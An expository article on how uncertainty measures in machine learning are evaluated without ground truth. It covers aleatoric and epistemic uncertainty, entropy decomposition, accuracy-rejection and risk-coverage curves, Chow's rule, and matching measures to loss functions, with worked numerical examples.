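# Testing uncertainty measures without ground truth: rejection curves, out-of-distribution detection and human disagreement

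## Why an uncertainty measure has no correct answers to be checked against

Uncertainty quantification is the part of machine learning that studies how far a user should rely on each prediction. A classifier that reads chest X-rays may output "pneumonia" for two patients but give only one of those predictions a high uncertainty score. The hospital can then send that patient's X-ray to a radiologist and accept the other prediction. The rule that produces the score is called an uncertainty measure. Researchers have proposed many such measures, and they can disagree about which of two predictions is more uncertain.

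Researchers can compare two classifiers by running both on labelled inputs that neither has seen and counting the errors. Comparing two uncertainty measures is harder because no data set includes correct uncertainty values. In *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker (2022) explain that researchers judge measures indirectly, by whether they improve predictions and decisions, because there are no "ground-truth uncertainties". The data contain neither the true probabilities of the outcomes nor the extent of the model's ignorance about those probabilities.

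### What one label reveals

Two patients with indistinguishable X-rays may differ in whether they have pneumonia, so the most anyone could learn from the X-ray is a probability for each label. These probabilities make up the outcome distribution, written $p^*(y \mid x)$ for label $y$ and input $x$. A standard data set contains only one label per input, drawn from this distribution. An X-ray with a 0.7 probability of pneumonia is labelled either "pneumonia" or "healthy", and if it is labelled "pneumonia", it has the same label as one with a probability of 0.99.

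The probability of an error can't be observed either. *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (Pignet, Regniez and Klein, 2025) treats the probability that the classifier is wrong about an input as one natural correct answer for an uncertainty score. If the classifier outputs "pneumonia" and the true probability of pneumonia for that input is 0.7, the correct score is 0.3. A test set shows only whether the prediction matched the label, which can happen by luck, and even the best possible prediction sometimes fails to match.

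Labels do allow checks on averages. If a model assigns probability 0.7 to a thousand inputs, about 700 of them should turn out positive. A model that passes this check at every probability level is calibrated. But passing does not show that the probability is right for each input. The model would pass if each input had a 0.7 probability of being positive, but it would also pass if 700 were certain to be positive and 300 were certain to be negative, even though 0.7 would then be wrong for every input.

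### Randomness and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome and remains even if the true probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's ignorance of those probabilities. Total uncertainty combines the two.

Suppose one coin is fair and another was drawn from a bag holding equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins, without anyone looking at it. To an observer, heads has probability one half for both coins, but the uncertainty is all aleatoric for the fair coin and all epistemic for the drawn one. A model that outputs one probability per label has to output 0.5 in both cases. As Hüllermeier and colleagues point out, a prediction in that form captures randomness in the outcome but cannot express doubt about the probability itself.

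Expressing the doubt takes a richer output, such as a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible outcome distributions. For the coin from the bag, it puts weight one half on "heads is certain" and one half on "tails is certain". Practitioners usually approximate it with an ensemble, a handful of networks trained separately for the same task. They treat each network's output as an equally weighted candidate for the true distribution and use the average as the prediction.

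The other common option is a credal set, which is a set of outcome distributions, usually convex, that are all treated as possible and given no weights. Its advocates argue that weights express more knowledge than an ignorant model has. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds credal sets from ensembles by taking, for each label, the lowest and highest probability that any network assigned to it. If one network gives heads a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01, the credal set includes every probability of heads from 0.01 to 0.99.

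More training data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, although textbooks often describe it as the part that more data can reduce. Young (2026) proved this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a small constructed case. Adding training data and seeing whether the epistemic score falls is therefore not a reliable check on the score. In Young's case, inputs come in two types. All the training inputs are of type 0, and their labels are fair coin flips. A hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, fixes the label of every type 1 input. Training data of this kind carry no information about the hidden bit, so the standard epistemic score for a type 1 input stays the same however many examples are added. One labelled example of type 1 would reduce it to zero.

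This case is extreme because the training data include nothing from the region that matters. Young also shows that the uncertainty does shrink if even a small share of the training inputs are of type 1, though with a tiny share it takes a very large sample. So uncertainty that is "reducible by more data" is reducible only by data from the relevant region. Young's second result is more awkward for anyone using ensembles. In some training regimes, the networks' disagreement goes to zero while real uncertainty about the hidden bit remains. In others, the disagreement is left over from the networks' random starting weights, and its size depends on a training setting. A falling score may therefore reflect only the training procedure.

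### The entropy decomposition

The most widely used way to turn a second-order distribution into numbers relies on Shannon entropy, which measures the spread of a distribution in bits:

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

With two labels, entropy is 0 when one label is certain and 1 bit when both have probability 0.5. Take an ensemble of $M$ networks with outputs $p_1,\dots,p_M$ and average $\bar p$. Then

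$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric: expected entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{epistemic: mutual information}}.$$

The expected entropy is the spread of each network's predicted probabilities, averaged over the networks. The mutual information is the extra spread that appears when one averages the probabilities themselves, and it grows with the networks' disagreement. It is also the number of bits one would expect to learn about the label by finding out which network has the true probabilities.

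Here are two ensembles of two networks each, with the probability that each network assigns to the positive label:

| Outputs | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Both ensembles make the same prediction with the same total uncertainty. When the outputs are 0.5 and 0.5, each has an entropy of one bit, which is the entire total because the networks agree. When the outputs are 0.99 and 0.01, each has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits, so nearly all of the total comes from disagreement between the networks.

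These figures describe the ensemble, and they can miss an error that its networks share. Suppose the true probability $p^*$ is 0.9 and both networks output 0.5. The epistemic score is then zero, although both networks are wrong by 0.4. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes estimated regret from realised regret. Regret is how much worse a prediction does than the best possible one, measured here by log loss. For a Bayesian model, mutual information is the expected regret under the model's own posterior distribution. The realised regret depends on $p^*$, which single labels do not reveal.

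Ordinary labels are enough to train a probability forecast and to compare it with others, because a loss such as log loss is lowest in expectation when the model outputs the true probabilities. This raises the question of whether another loss could do the same for second-order distributions.

Under both ensembles in the table, the next label is positive with probability 0.5. Any given second-order prediction therefore has the same expected loss under both, if the loss is computed from that prediction and one label. No such loss can make "0.5 and 0.5" the uniquely best answer for one state of belief and "0.99 and 0.01" the uniquely best answer for the other. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, proved a broader result for two large families of losses, roughly those that push a model towards concentrated second-order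 predictions and those that push it towards spread-out ones. In both families, some other prediction can achieve a lower expected loss than the one that accurately reports the model's belief. Some losses that penalise mistakes on one class more heavily than mistakes on another fall outside both families.

Bengs and colleagues also identify a deeper difficulty, which is that no true second-order distribution exists. The true outcome distribution is a fixed fact about the input, even if nobody observes it. A second-order distribution is the learner's spread over candidate probabilities and depends on the learner's initial assumptions, so a larger data set would not contain a true one either.

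A second label for the same input does help. Two tosses of the fair coin match half the time, while two tosses of the coin from the bag always match. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) uses this idea to train a model on pairs of responses to each input, and proves that if the model is calibrated on the pairs, it yields confidence intervals for the true probabilities. Such pairs are rare, but a few data sets have many human labels for each input. These come closest to showing the outcome distribution, provided the labellers' votes can be treated as draws from it.

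### Predictor, representation, measure and test

A typical published result is that method A catches errors better than method B. That result depends on four components that can vary independently. The predictor outputs the label. The representation, such as a second-order distribution or a credal set, describes the uncertainty about the outcome probabilities. The measure reduces the representation to one number, and the test compares that number with something observable. The software library *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division, with separate stages for modifying a model, representing its uncertainty, computing scores or decisions from that representation, and evaluating the result.

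Changing the measure can reverse the ranking of two inputs even when the networks and their outputs stay the same. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, describe a family of measures with one member for each choice of loss function. Log loss gives the entropy decomposition above. Zero-one loss, which counts only whether the predicted label is right, gives an epistemic score that ignores disagreement unless the networks predict different labels. Suppose two networks give the positive label probabilities of 0.99 and 0.55 on one input, and 0.55 and 0.47 on another. Mutual information is about 0.24 bits for the first input and below 0.01 for the second, so it ranks the first as far more uncertain. The zero-one score ranks the second higher, at 0.03 against 0, because both networks predict the positive label on the first input.

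More often the predictor changes as well, and then it is easy to credit the wrong component for an improvement. This happened in an experiment by Hofman and colleagues on active learning, where a model's uncertainty scores decide which unlabelled inputs people should label next, and the better method reaches high accuracy with fewer labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, ensembles clearly beat a single network that used margin sampling, a strong selection rule that picks inputs whose two most probable labels are nearly tied. Most of the advantage came from the ensembles' better predictions rather than their uncertainty estimates, because ensembles that picked their inputs at random already matched the single network with margin sampling.

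The remedy is to hold components fixed, as random selection does in active learning. Wang and colleagues do this for representations by deriving a second-order distribution and a credal set from the same network outputs.

### The premises behind a proxy test

With no correct values to compare against, researchers use proxy tests, whose results they can observe and take as evidence of a measure's quality. In one test, they reject the most uncertain predictions and record the accuracy on the rest, which gives an accuracy–rejection curve. In another, they check whether scores are higher on out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. In a third, they compare scores with disagreement among human labellers.

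When a measure does well on the task, we can conclude that it is a good measure of epistemic, aleatoric or total uncertainty only if three premises are true, and any of them could be false.

1. *The score that solves the task best is the quantity the measure stands for.* Pignet and colleagues use a criterion of this form: a metric for uncertainty scores is valid if the true quantity maximises it. The premise fails if some other quantity would do better on the task. A measure could then climb the ranking by drifting away from what its name promises, and a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty could lose to it.

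2. *Differences in the result come from the measure and not from the predictor.* Many methods supply both the label and the score, as Paplhám and colleagues note, so a comparison between two methods is also a comparison between two predictors. The premise fails if the winning method simply makes fewer mistakes.

3. *The test data resemble the cases in which the measure will be used.* A score that ranks X-rays well at the hospital that supplied the training data may rank them badly at a hospital with a different scanner or sicker patients. The premise fails if the order of the measures changes between the benchmark and the clinic.

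## Accuracy–rejection curves and selective risk

Hühn and Hüllermeier explained the reasoning behind the rejection test in *FR3*, a 2009 paper on a rule-based classifier. A reliable uncertainty score should correlate with the probability of a correct decision, so accuracy should improve when the classifier abstains on every input whose score exceeds a threshold. The test needs only a labelled test set and one score per input.

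### Building the curve

1. Run the model on the test set and record a predicted label and an uncertainty score for each input.
2. Sort the inputs from the lowest score to the highest.
3. Reject a chosen share from the uncertain end, such as the top 10%.
4. Compute the accuracy on the inputs that remain.
5. Repeat for other shares, and plot accuracy against the share rejected.

Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2010), in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, computed each curve at 500 rejection rates, 0.2 percentage points apart. The curve starts at the classifier's accuracy with no predictions rejected. At 100% rejection no predictions remain, so they set the accuracy there to 100% by convention.

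Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions and we rank them from most to least certain. The 5th, 9th and 10th are wrong. The table compares this ranking with a random one and with a perfect one, which puts the three errors last.

| Rejected | Retained | Accuracy with this score | Random order (expected) | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 9 | 7/9 = 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
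| 2 | 8 | 7/8 = 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 7 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 4/4 = 1 | 0.70 | 1 |

The first two rejections remove errors, and accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.88. The next three remove the 8th, 7th and 6th predictions, which are all correct. The error in 5th place is now one of five predictions instead of one of eight, so accuracy falls to 0.80. Rejecting the 5th prediction raises it to 1. In general, rejecting a batch of predictions raises accuracy only if the batch is less accurate than the predictions that remain.

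A dip does not necessarily mean the score is bad. The 5th prediction may have had a 95% chance of being right and failed anyway. On an unlimited test set, such chance errors average out, and a score that ranks inputs by their true probability of error gives a curve that never falls.

The random baseline is flat because a random subset of predictions has, on average, the same accuracy as the whole set. The perfect curve comes from rejecting every wrong prediction before any correct one. If the classifier's accuracy is $a$, this curve has height $a/(1-r)$ at rejection rate $r$ until it reaches 1 at $r = 1-a$, the original error rate.

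No real score can be expected to match the perfect curve, because the perfect ordering uses the labels. If each of the ten predictions had a 0.7 chance of being right, no score computed from the inputs could beat the flat line on average. But if three of the ten turned out wrong, the perfect curve would still reach 1 once those three were rejected. The gap between a measured curve and the perfect one therefore reflects both poor ranking and randomness in the labels.

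### Coverage and selective risk

Much of the literature plots the same information as error against coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe the system as a pair: a classifier $f$ and a selection function $g$, where $g(x)=1$ if the system answers on input $x$ and $g(x)=0$ if it rejects. (They also allow $g$ to be a probability of answering.) Coverage and selective risk are then

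$$\phi(g)=\mathbb{E}[g(x)],\qquad R(f,g)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\phi(g)},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. Coverage is the share of inputs that receive an answer, and selective risk is the average loss on those inputs. On a test set, averages over the test inputs replace the expectations.

Without the division by coverage, a system could lower its risk just by answering less often, even if it rejected inputs at random. In the ten-prediction example, after two rejections the coverage is 0.8 and one of the ten inputs still produces a wrong answer. The selective risk is therefore $0.1/0.8 = 0.125$, which is one minus the accuracy of 7/8.

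Under zero-one (0/1) loss, accuracy at rejection rate $r$ equals one minus the selective risk at coverage $1-r$, for every $r$. Flipping both axes therefore turns an accuracy–rejection curve into a risk–coverage curve, and the two contain the same information.

Selective risk is more general because it works with any loss, and the choice of loss can change which score looks best. Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, study labels with a natural order, such as credit ratings from "poor" to "excellent". A prediction split evenly between "poor" and "excellent" has an entropy of one bit, and so does one split evenly between "good" and "very good". The two are equally risky under 0/1 loss, but the first is much riskier if the loss counts how many ratings the prediction is off by. Haas and Hüllermeier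 therefore tested scores against both the misclassification rate and the mean absolute error. Their own measures, which account for label order, detected errors significantly better than the standard entropy and variance measures.

### Chow's rule

A risk–coverage curve describes every rejection rate at once. To decide about a particular input, one also needs to know what rejecting it costs.

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs $c$, for instance the price of a radiologist's time. Let $T(x)$ be the predictor's expected loss on input $x$, which under 0/1 loss is the probability that its answer is wrong. Answering costs $T(x)$ on average. Rejecting costs $c$ whatever the label turns out to be. The cheaper choice is to reject when

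$$T(x) > c.$$

The overall expected loss is the average of these losses over all inputs, and the decision on one input does not change the loss on any other. A rule that makes the choice with the lower expected loss on every input therefore minimizes the overall expected loss. It is called Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who studied character recognition in the 1950s.

If the predictor always outputs the most probable label, then $T(x) = 1-\max_y p^*(y\mid x)$, and the rule rejects when that label's true probability is below $1-c$. For example, if a radiologist's reading costs a hospital one fifth as much as a misdiagnosis, the hospital should refer every X-ray whose top label has a true probability below 0.8. With two labels, the top label's probability is always at least 0.5, so the hospital should never refer if a reading costs at least half as much as a misdiagnosis.

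Many users cannot quantify how bad an error is and would rather fix the coverage. The best ordering of inputs stays the same. Suppose a selector answers on an input with a 0.4 chance of error and rejects an equally common one with a 0.1 chance. Swapping the two leaves coverage unchanged and lowers the selective risk. The selector is optimal only when no such swap remains, which means it accepts exactly the inputs with the lowest $T(x)$. In a third formulation, the goal is the largest coverage that keeps selective risk below a target. The 2021 version of *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* noted that nobody had formally established the best strategy for this formulation in general, even with the true probabilities known. Paplhám and colleagues report that research has since shown that the best strategy in all three formulations is to threshold the expected loss.

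The threshold also determines how many correct predictions are rejected for each error avoided. At a threshold of 0.2, the next inputs to be rejected have a 0.2 chance of error. Rejecting another 1% of all inputs then removes wrong answers on 0.2% of all inputs and right answers on 0.8%, or four correct predictions for each error.

All of this assumes that $T(x)$ is known, but in practice a model only estimates it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. This could help if, for example, a network is overconfident only about pneumonia. A predicted probability of 0.8 may then correspond to a true probability of 0.6 for "pneumonia" but 0.8 for "healthy", and a single threshold would treat the two predictions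 alike.

### From character recognition to uncertainty measures

*An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) addresses machine reading of characters corrupted by worn print or noisy devices, and gives two criteria. One minimises expected risk, using weights assigned beforehand to the consequences of each decision. The other minimises the error rate for a given rejection rate. An accuracy–rejection curve displays this error rate for all rejection rates. Chow returned to the trade-off in 1970. According to Nadeem and colleagues' summary of that paper, the error rate falls steadily as the rejection rate rises, and the optimal trade-off requires exact knowledge of the probabilities.

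Researchers used accuracy–rejection curves before anyone wrote a paper about them. Hühn and Hüllermeier refer to "so-called accuracy-rejection curves" as the typical way to plot such results. Nadeem and colleagues formally defined the curves and proposed using them to choose among classifiers that predict disease from gene-expression data. Earlier comparisons had required every classifier to label every sample, on the assumption that the best classifier without rejection would also be the best with it.

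That assumption often failed. Curves crossed in 43 of their 90 experiments with synthetic data. In one, a support vector machine had about 87% accuracy with no rejection and a random forest had 85%, but the random forest was more accurate at a rejection rate of 50%. A ranking made at one rejection rate may therefore not hold at another.

El-Yaniv and Wiener adopted the term "selective classification" and asked what trade-offs are achievable when the true distribution is unknown. They studied the noise-free case, in which some classifier in the family under consideration labels every input correctly. A learner then never errs if it keeps every classifier in the family that fits the training data and answers only where all of them agree. The correct classifier is among those kept, so a unanimous answer must be right. However, even with linear classifiers, for some distributions any learner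 that guarantees zero error must reject every input. El-Yaniv and Wiener also point out that the optimal selection function in this setting does not come from thresholding a classifier's soft scores, which is the usual approach.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) brought the approach to deep learning in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Given a trained network, they looked for a cut-off on its confidence score that keeps the error rate on the inputs it answers below a target with high probability. Their CIFAR-10 network got about 6.5% of photographs wrong when it answered on all of them. With a target of 1%, it answered on 78.6% of the test photographs and got 0.92% of those wrong. Choosing such a cut-off is part of the later question of when a model should defer.

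By this point the classifier was fixed and the score was under study, which is how researchers now use the curves to compare uncertainty measures. For example, *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) uses prediction with abstention as one of two tasks to show that its new measures are competitive.

### Order, not magnitude

The curve uses the scores only to sort the inputs, so any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, such as dividing by ten or taking the logarithm of positive values, leaves it unchanged. For example, if one measure gives three inputs error probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and another gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the two curves will be identical, although at most one set of probabilities can be correct.

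Geifman and El-Yaniv treat this as an advantage. The largest output of a network's final layer, which they call the softmax response, is often a poor estimate of the probability that the network is right, but it can still rank inputs well. The score's magnitude does matter for Chow's rule, which compares the score with a cost. With a cut-off of 0.2, a hospital would reject none of the three inputs under the first measure and all three under the second.

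The invariance also makes comparisons fairer. Another plot shows accuracy on all inputs whose confidence exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.9. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, object that an overconfident network has many more inputs above 0.9 than a cautious one, so the plot compares groups of different sizes. They recommend plotting accuracy against the share of inputs rejected, which makes the curves less sensitive to temperature scaling. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities, which makes all its predictions sharper or flatter.

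"Less sensitive" is the right phrase, because with three or more labels temperature scaling can change the order of the inputs. Take two inputs with these predicted probabilities:

- Input A has 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01.
- Input B has 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16.

Prediction A has a higher largest probability than prediction B, so this measure ranks A as more certain. A temperature of one half squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to one. The largest probability becomes 0.85 for A and 0.90 for B, which reverses the ranking. An increasing transformation of the final score cannot change the ranking, but a transformation of the outputs used to compute the score can. Researchers therefore need to settle the temperature before they compare measures.

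### Few inputs at high rejection rates

A good measure should show its advantage most clearly at the right-hand side of a curve, where there is the least evidence. With $n$ test inputs, the accuracy at rejection rate $r$ is computed from $n(1-r)$ labels. One of the gene-expression data sets that Nadeem and colleagues used covers 62 people, 39 of them with colon cancer. At 90% rejection, about six people remain, and a single error changes the accuracy by about 17 percentage points. Nadeem and colleagues averaged 100 curves from different splits of the data, which smooths the curve, but every split uses the same 62 people.

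Geifman and El-Yaniv use a bound that shows how little a small retained set can establish. Suppose $k$ of $m$ retained predictions are wrong, and let $b$ solve

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}b^j(1-b)^{m-j}=\delta.$$

For a cut-off chosen in advance, the probability that the true error rate exceeds $b$ is less than $\delta$. With no errors, the equation reduces to $b = 1-\delta^{1/m}$. The ten-prediction example ends with four correct answers out of four, which at $\delta = 0.05$ is compatible with a true error rate of up to 53%. A hundred correct out of a hundred would lower the limit to 3%.

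A confident mistake lowers the curve more than any other, because it stays in the retained set almost to the end. If the 1st prediction in the example were wrong and the 5th right, the curve would begin with the same three values, 0.70, 0.78 and 0.88. It would then fall with every further rejection, reaching 1/2 with two predictions left and 0 with one. One mislabelled test image can have this effect. Summary numbers are also affected. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) show in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* that the area under a risk–coverage curve gives the most weight to the most confident inputs, and that its usual finite-sample estimate is in general biased.

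Published curves are usually less reliable than they look. Hühn and Hüllermeier's classifier predicted the federal state from sunshine measurements in a German weather data set with 422 entries. Its accuracy rose from 52.6% to 86.6% as one of their scores rejected more entries, but the 86.6% was measured at 3.8% coverage, or on about 16 entries. Printing the number of retained inputs next to the accuracy would make this clear.

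### What a rising curve proves

An accuracy–rejection curve rises whenever errors are more common among inputs with high uncertainty scores, even if the score is unrelated to the model's uncertainty.

A hypothetical classifier is tested on 1,000 X-rays, of which 200 come from a portable machine that produces poorer pictures. It is right on 95% of the ordinary X-rays and 70% of the portable ones, or 90% overall. If the uncertainty score is 1 for a portable X-ray and 0 for any other, with ties broken at random, expected accuracy rises to about 92% at a rejection rate of 10% and to 95% at 20%, where it levels off. This is a respectable curve, even though the score ignores the classifier's outputs and gives every portable X-ray the same value. Scores based on patient age or image sharpness might produce equally good curves.

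A rising curve shows only that a score is of some use for finding errors. Comparing scores is more informative, provided that the predictor stays the same. As Ashukha and colleagues point out, detecting one model's errors is a different classification problem from detecting another's. When the random forest overtook the support vector machine, the cause could have been a better ordering of predictions, different mistakes, or both.

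Geifman and El-Yaniv avoided this confusion by comparing two scores on the same network, the softmax response and MC-dropout. MC-dropout runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the output for the top label varies. The two curves nearly coincided on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the softmax response did far better, with an error rate of 10% at 60% coverage, against more than 20% for MC-dropout. Since the predictions were the same, the gap must come from how the scores ordered them, so the simpler softmax response was the better score for rejecting inputs on that network.

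A score can have the best accuracy–rejection curve without measuring what it is named for. Hühn and Hüllermeier tested two scores designed to capture different things. Conflict is high when the classifier's rules support two labels at once. Ignorance is high when the rules support neither, as happens for inputs unlike any in the training data. Across 30 data sets, rejecting by conflict improved accuracy on all 30, and rejecting by ignorance improved it on 29. On a data set about eucalyptus trees, accuracy without rejection was 64.5%. Rejecting by conflict raised it to 89.5% at 22% coverage, and rejecting by ignorance raised it to 92.9% at 24% coverage. Hühn and Hüllermeier concluded that both scores reliably indicate the uncertainty in a decision, and the results support this for finding errors. But the curves would have looked much the same if the scores' names had been swapped, so they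 are not evidence that one score captures conflict and the other ignorance.

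## Which kind of uncertainty a rejection curve rewards

Many scores produce a rising curve, but ordering inputs by expected loss produces the best possible one. This order is optimal at any single coverage, and Hofman and colleagues proved that it also minimizes the expected area under the loss–rejection curve, which plots selective risk against the share of inputs rejected.

### Why ordering by expected loss is best

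Take $n$ test inputs and a fixed predictor. A score puts the inputs in an order, from the most certain (position 1) to the least certain (position $n$). Let $c_{(j)}$ be the expected loss on the input in position $j$, averaged over the labels that this input could have. If $k$ inputs remain, the expected loss on them is the average of $c_{(1)},\dots,c_{(k)}$. The expected area under the curve is the average of these values over all $k$:

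$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_{(j)}\;=\;\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_j\,c_{(j)},\qquad w_j=\frac1j+\frac1{j+1}+\dots+\frac1n.$$

The right-hand side groups the terms by position. The input in position $j$ is in the retained set whenever $k$ is at least $j$, and it then contributes $1/k$ of its expected loss.

The weights $w_j$ fall from position 1 to position $n$. Suppose that positions $i<j$ are in the wrong order, so that $c_{(i)}>c_{(j)}$. Swapping the two inputs changes the weighted sum by

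$$-(w_i-w_j)\,(c_{(i)}-c_{(j)}),$$

which is negative, so the area shrinks. The area is smallest when no such pair remains, which means that the expected losses never decrease from position 1 to position $n$. Mathematicians know this fact as the rearrangement inequality: a sum of products is smallest when the two lists run in opposite directions.

Suppose three inputs have expected losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The best order, which retains the inputs with the lowest expected loss first, gives average losses of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.3 as the retained set grows, and an area of 0.18. The reverse order gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and an area of 0.43.

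### Matching the measure to the loss

The expected losses in the proof depend on the true probabilities, which nobody has. A learner with a second-order distribution can instead average the expected loss over its candidate distributions. For a fixed prediction, this gives the same result as computing the expected loss once, under the average distribution $\bar p$. If the learner also predicts with $\bar p$, the results for log loss, Brier loss and 0/1 loss are

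$$H(\bar p),\qquad 1-\sum_y \bar p(y)^2,\qquad 1-\max_y \bar p(y).$$

(The Brier loss is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the observed label and 0 for the others.) Each formula is the total uncertainty under its loss. A rejection curve therefore rewards the measure of total uncertainty that matches the loss on its vertical axis.

All three formulas depend only on the average prediction, so a single network that output this average would have the same curve. The score that suits this test best does not use the disagreement between networks, which is what a second-order distribution adds.

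With two labels, the choice among the three formulas makes no difference to the order, as Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) note in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, an earlier version of the same work. Each formula falls as the larger probability rises. With three labels, they can disagree:

| Predicted probabilities | Log (bits) | Brier | 0/1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
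| 0.55, 0.225, 0.225 | 1.44 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

If the probabilities are accurate, the top label is more likely to be wrong in the upper row, so a user who wants to avoid errors should reject that input first. Entropy ranks the two inputs in the opposite order because it also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other labels.

Hofman and colleagues tested the matching rule on Covertype, a data set for predicting forest cover type from cartographic data. Their model was a random forest of 20 decision trees, each with a maximum depth of five, which they treated as an ensemble. They scored 10,000 test inputs with each of the three total-uncertainty measures and computed the area under the loss–rejection curve for each of the three losses. The table gives the areas averaged over three runs, and lower is better.

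| Loss on the vertical axis | Log measure | Brier measure | 0/1 measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.942 |
| Brier | 0.368 | 0.358 | 0.356 |
| 0/1 | 0.234 | 0.217 | 0.204 |

Matching the measure to the user's loss helps most in the bottom row, where the user counts errors and the 0/1 measure beats entropy by 0.030, with standard deviations of 0.004 or less. In the other two rows, the matching measure and a competitor differ by only 0.001 and 0.002, well within the variation between runs. These ties are consistent with the proof, which orders inputs by their true expected loss, whereas the forest only estimates it. Hofman and colleagues warn that poor estimates make the ranking less accurate and reduce the gain from matching.

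The practical advice is therefore strongest for the most common case, plots of accuracy with more than two labels. The scores compared on such a plot should include one minus the largest average probability. A new measure that beats entropy there may do so because it is closer to that simple score.

### Splitting the expected loss

The expected loss $T(x)$ has two parts. The aleatoric part, $A(x)$, is the expected loss of the best possible prediction, and the rest is the regret:

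$$E(x)=T(x)-A(x).$$

A measure of epistemic uncertainty is an estimate of the true regret. Paplhám and colleagues give both parts for several losses. In the table, $q$ is the model's predicted distribution and $\hat y$ is its predicted label. The last column assumes that the only labels are "cat" and "dog", that the true probability of "cat" is 0.9, and that the model gives "cat" 0.55.

| Loss | Aleatoric part $A$ | Regret $E$ | Values for the example |
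|---|---|---|---|
| Log | $H(p^*)$ | $\sum_y p^*(y)\log_2\frac{p^*(y)}{q(y)}$ | 0.47 and 0.42 bits |
| Brier | $1-\sum_y p^*(y)^2$ | $\sum_y (q(y)-p^*(y))^2$ | 0.18 and 0.245 |
| 0/1 | $1-\max_y p^*(y)$ | $\max_y p^*(y)-p^*(\hat y)$ | 0.1 and 0 |

The model's probability is far off, but its 0/1 regret is zero because "cat" is still the right answer to give. So whether a model's ignorance matters depends on the loss.

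### Separate curves for aleatoric and epistemic scores

Researchers often draw separate rejection curves for aleatoric and epistemic measures, and treat each curve as a test of its measure. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), for example, uses such curves to compare how well different ensemble methods quantify the two kinds of uncertainty. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) also plots separate curves for total, aleatoric and epistemic measures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

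Hofman and colleagues call this practice "somewhat questionable", because total uncertainty is the best score for the task. An example with two ensembles of coins shows how badly it can go wrong.

Half of a model's inputs are fair coins, marked as fair. The other half are coins from a bag in which four out of five are two-headed and the rest are two-tailed. The model is given these proportions but not which kind of coin it has drawn. It predicts heads for every toss.

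On the fair coins, the model is right half the time and nobody could do better, so $T=0.5$, $A=0.5$ and $E=0$. On the bag coins, the outcome is certain for anyone who has seen the coin, but the model is wrong 20% of the time, so on average $T=0.2$, $A=0$ and $E=0.2$. Accuracy over all inputs is 0.65.

| Share rejected | Highest epistemic uncertainty first | Highest total uncertainty first |
|---|---|---|
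| 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The epistemic score measures exactly what the model does not know, so it rejects the bag coins first and keeps the fair ones, on which the model can only guess. The curve therefore falls, and no other ranking of the two kinds of coin gives a worse one. An epistemic score that mistook the fair coins for unfamiliar ones would produce the best curve in the table. The accurate epistemic score also does worst under log loss, because the fair coins still have more total uncertainty (1 bit) than the bag coins (0.72 bits, all of it epistemic).

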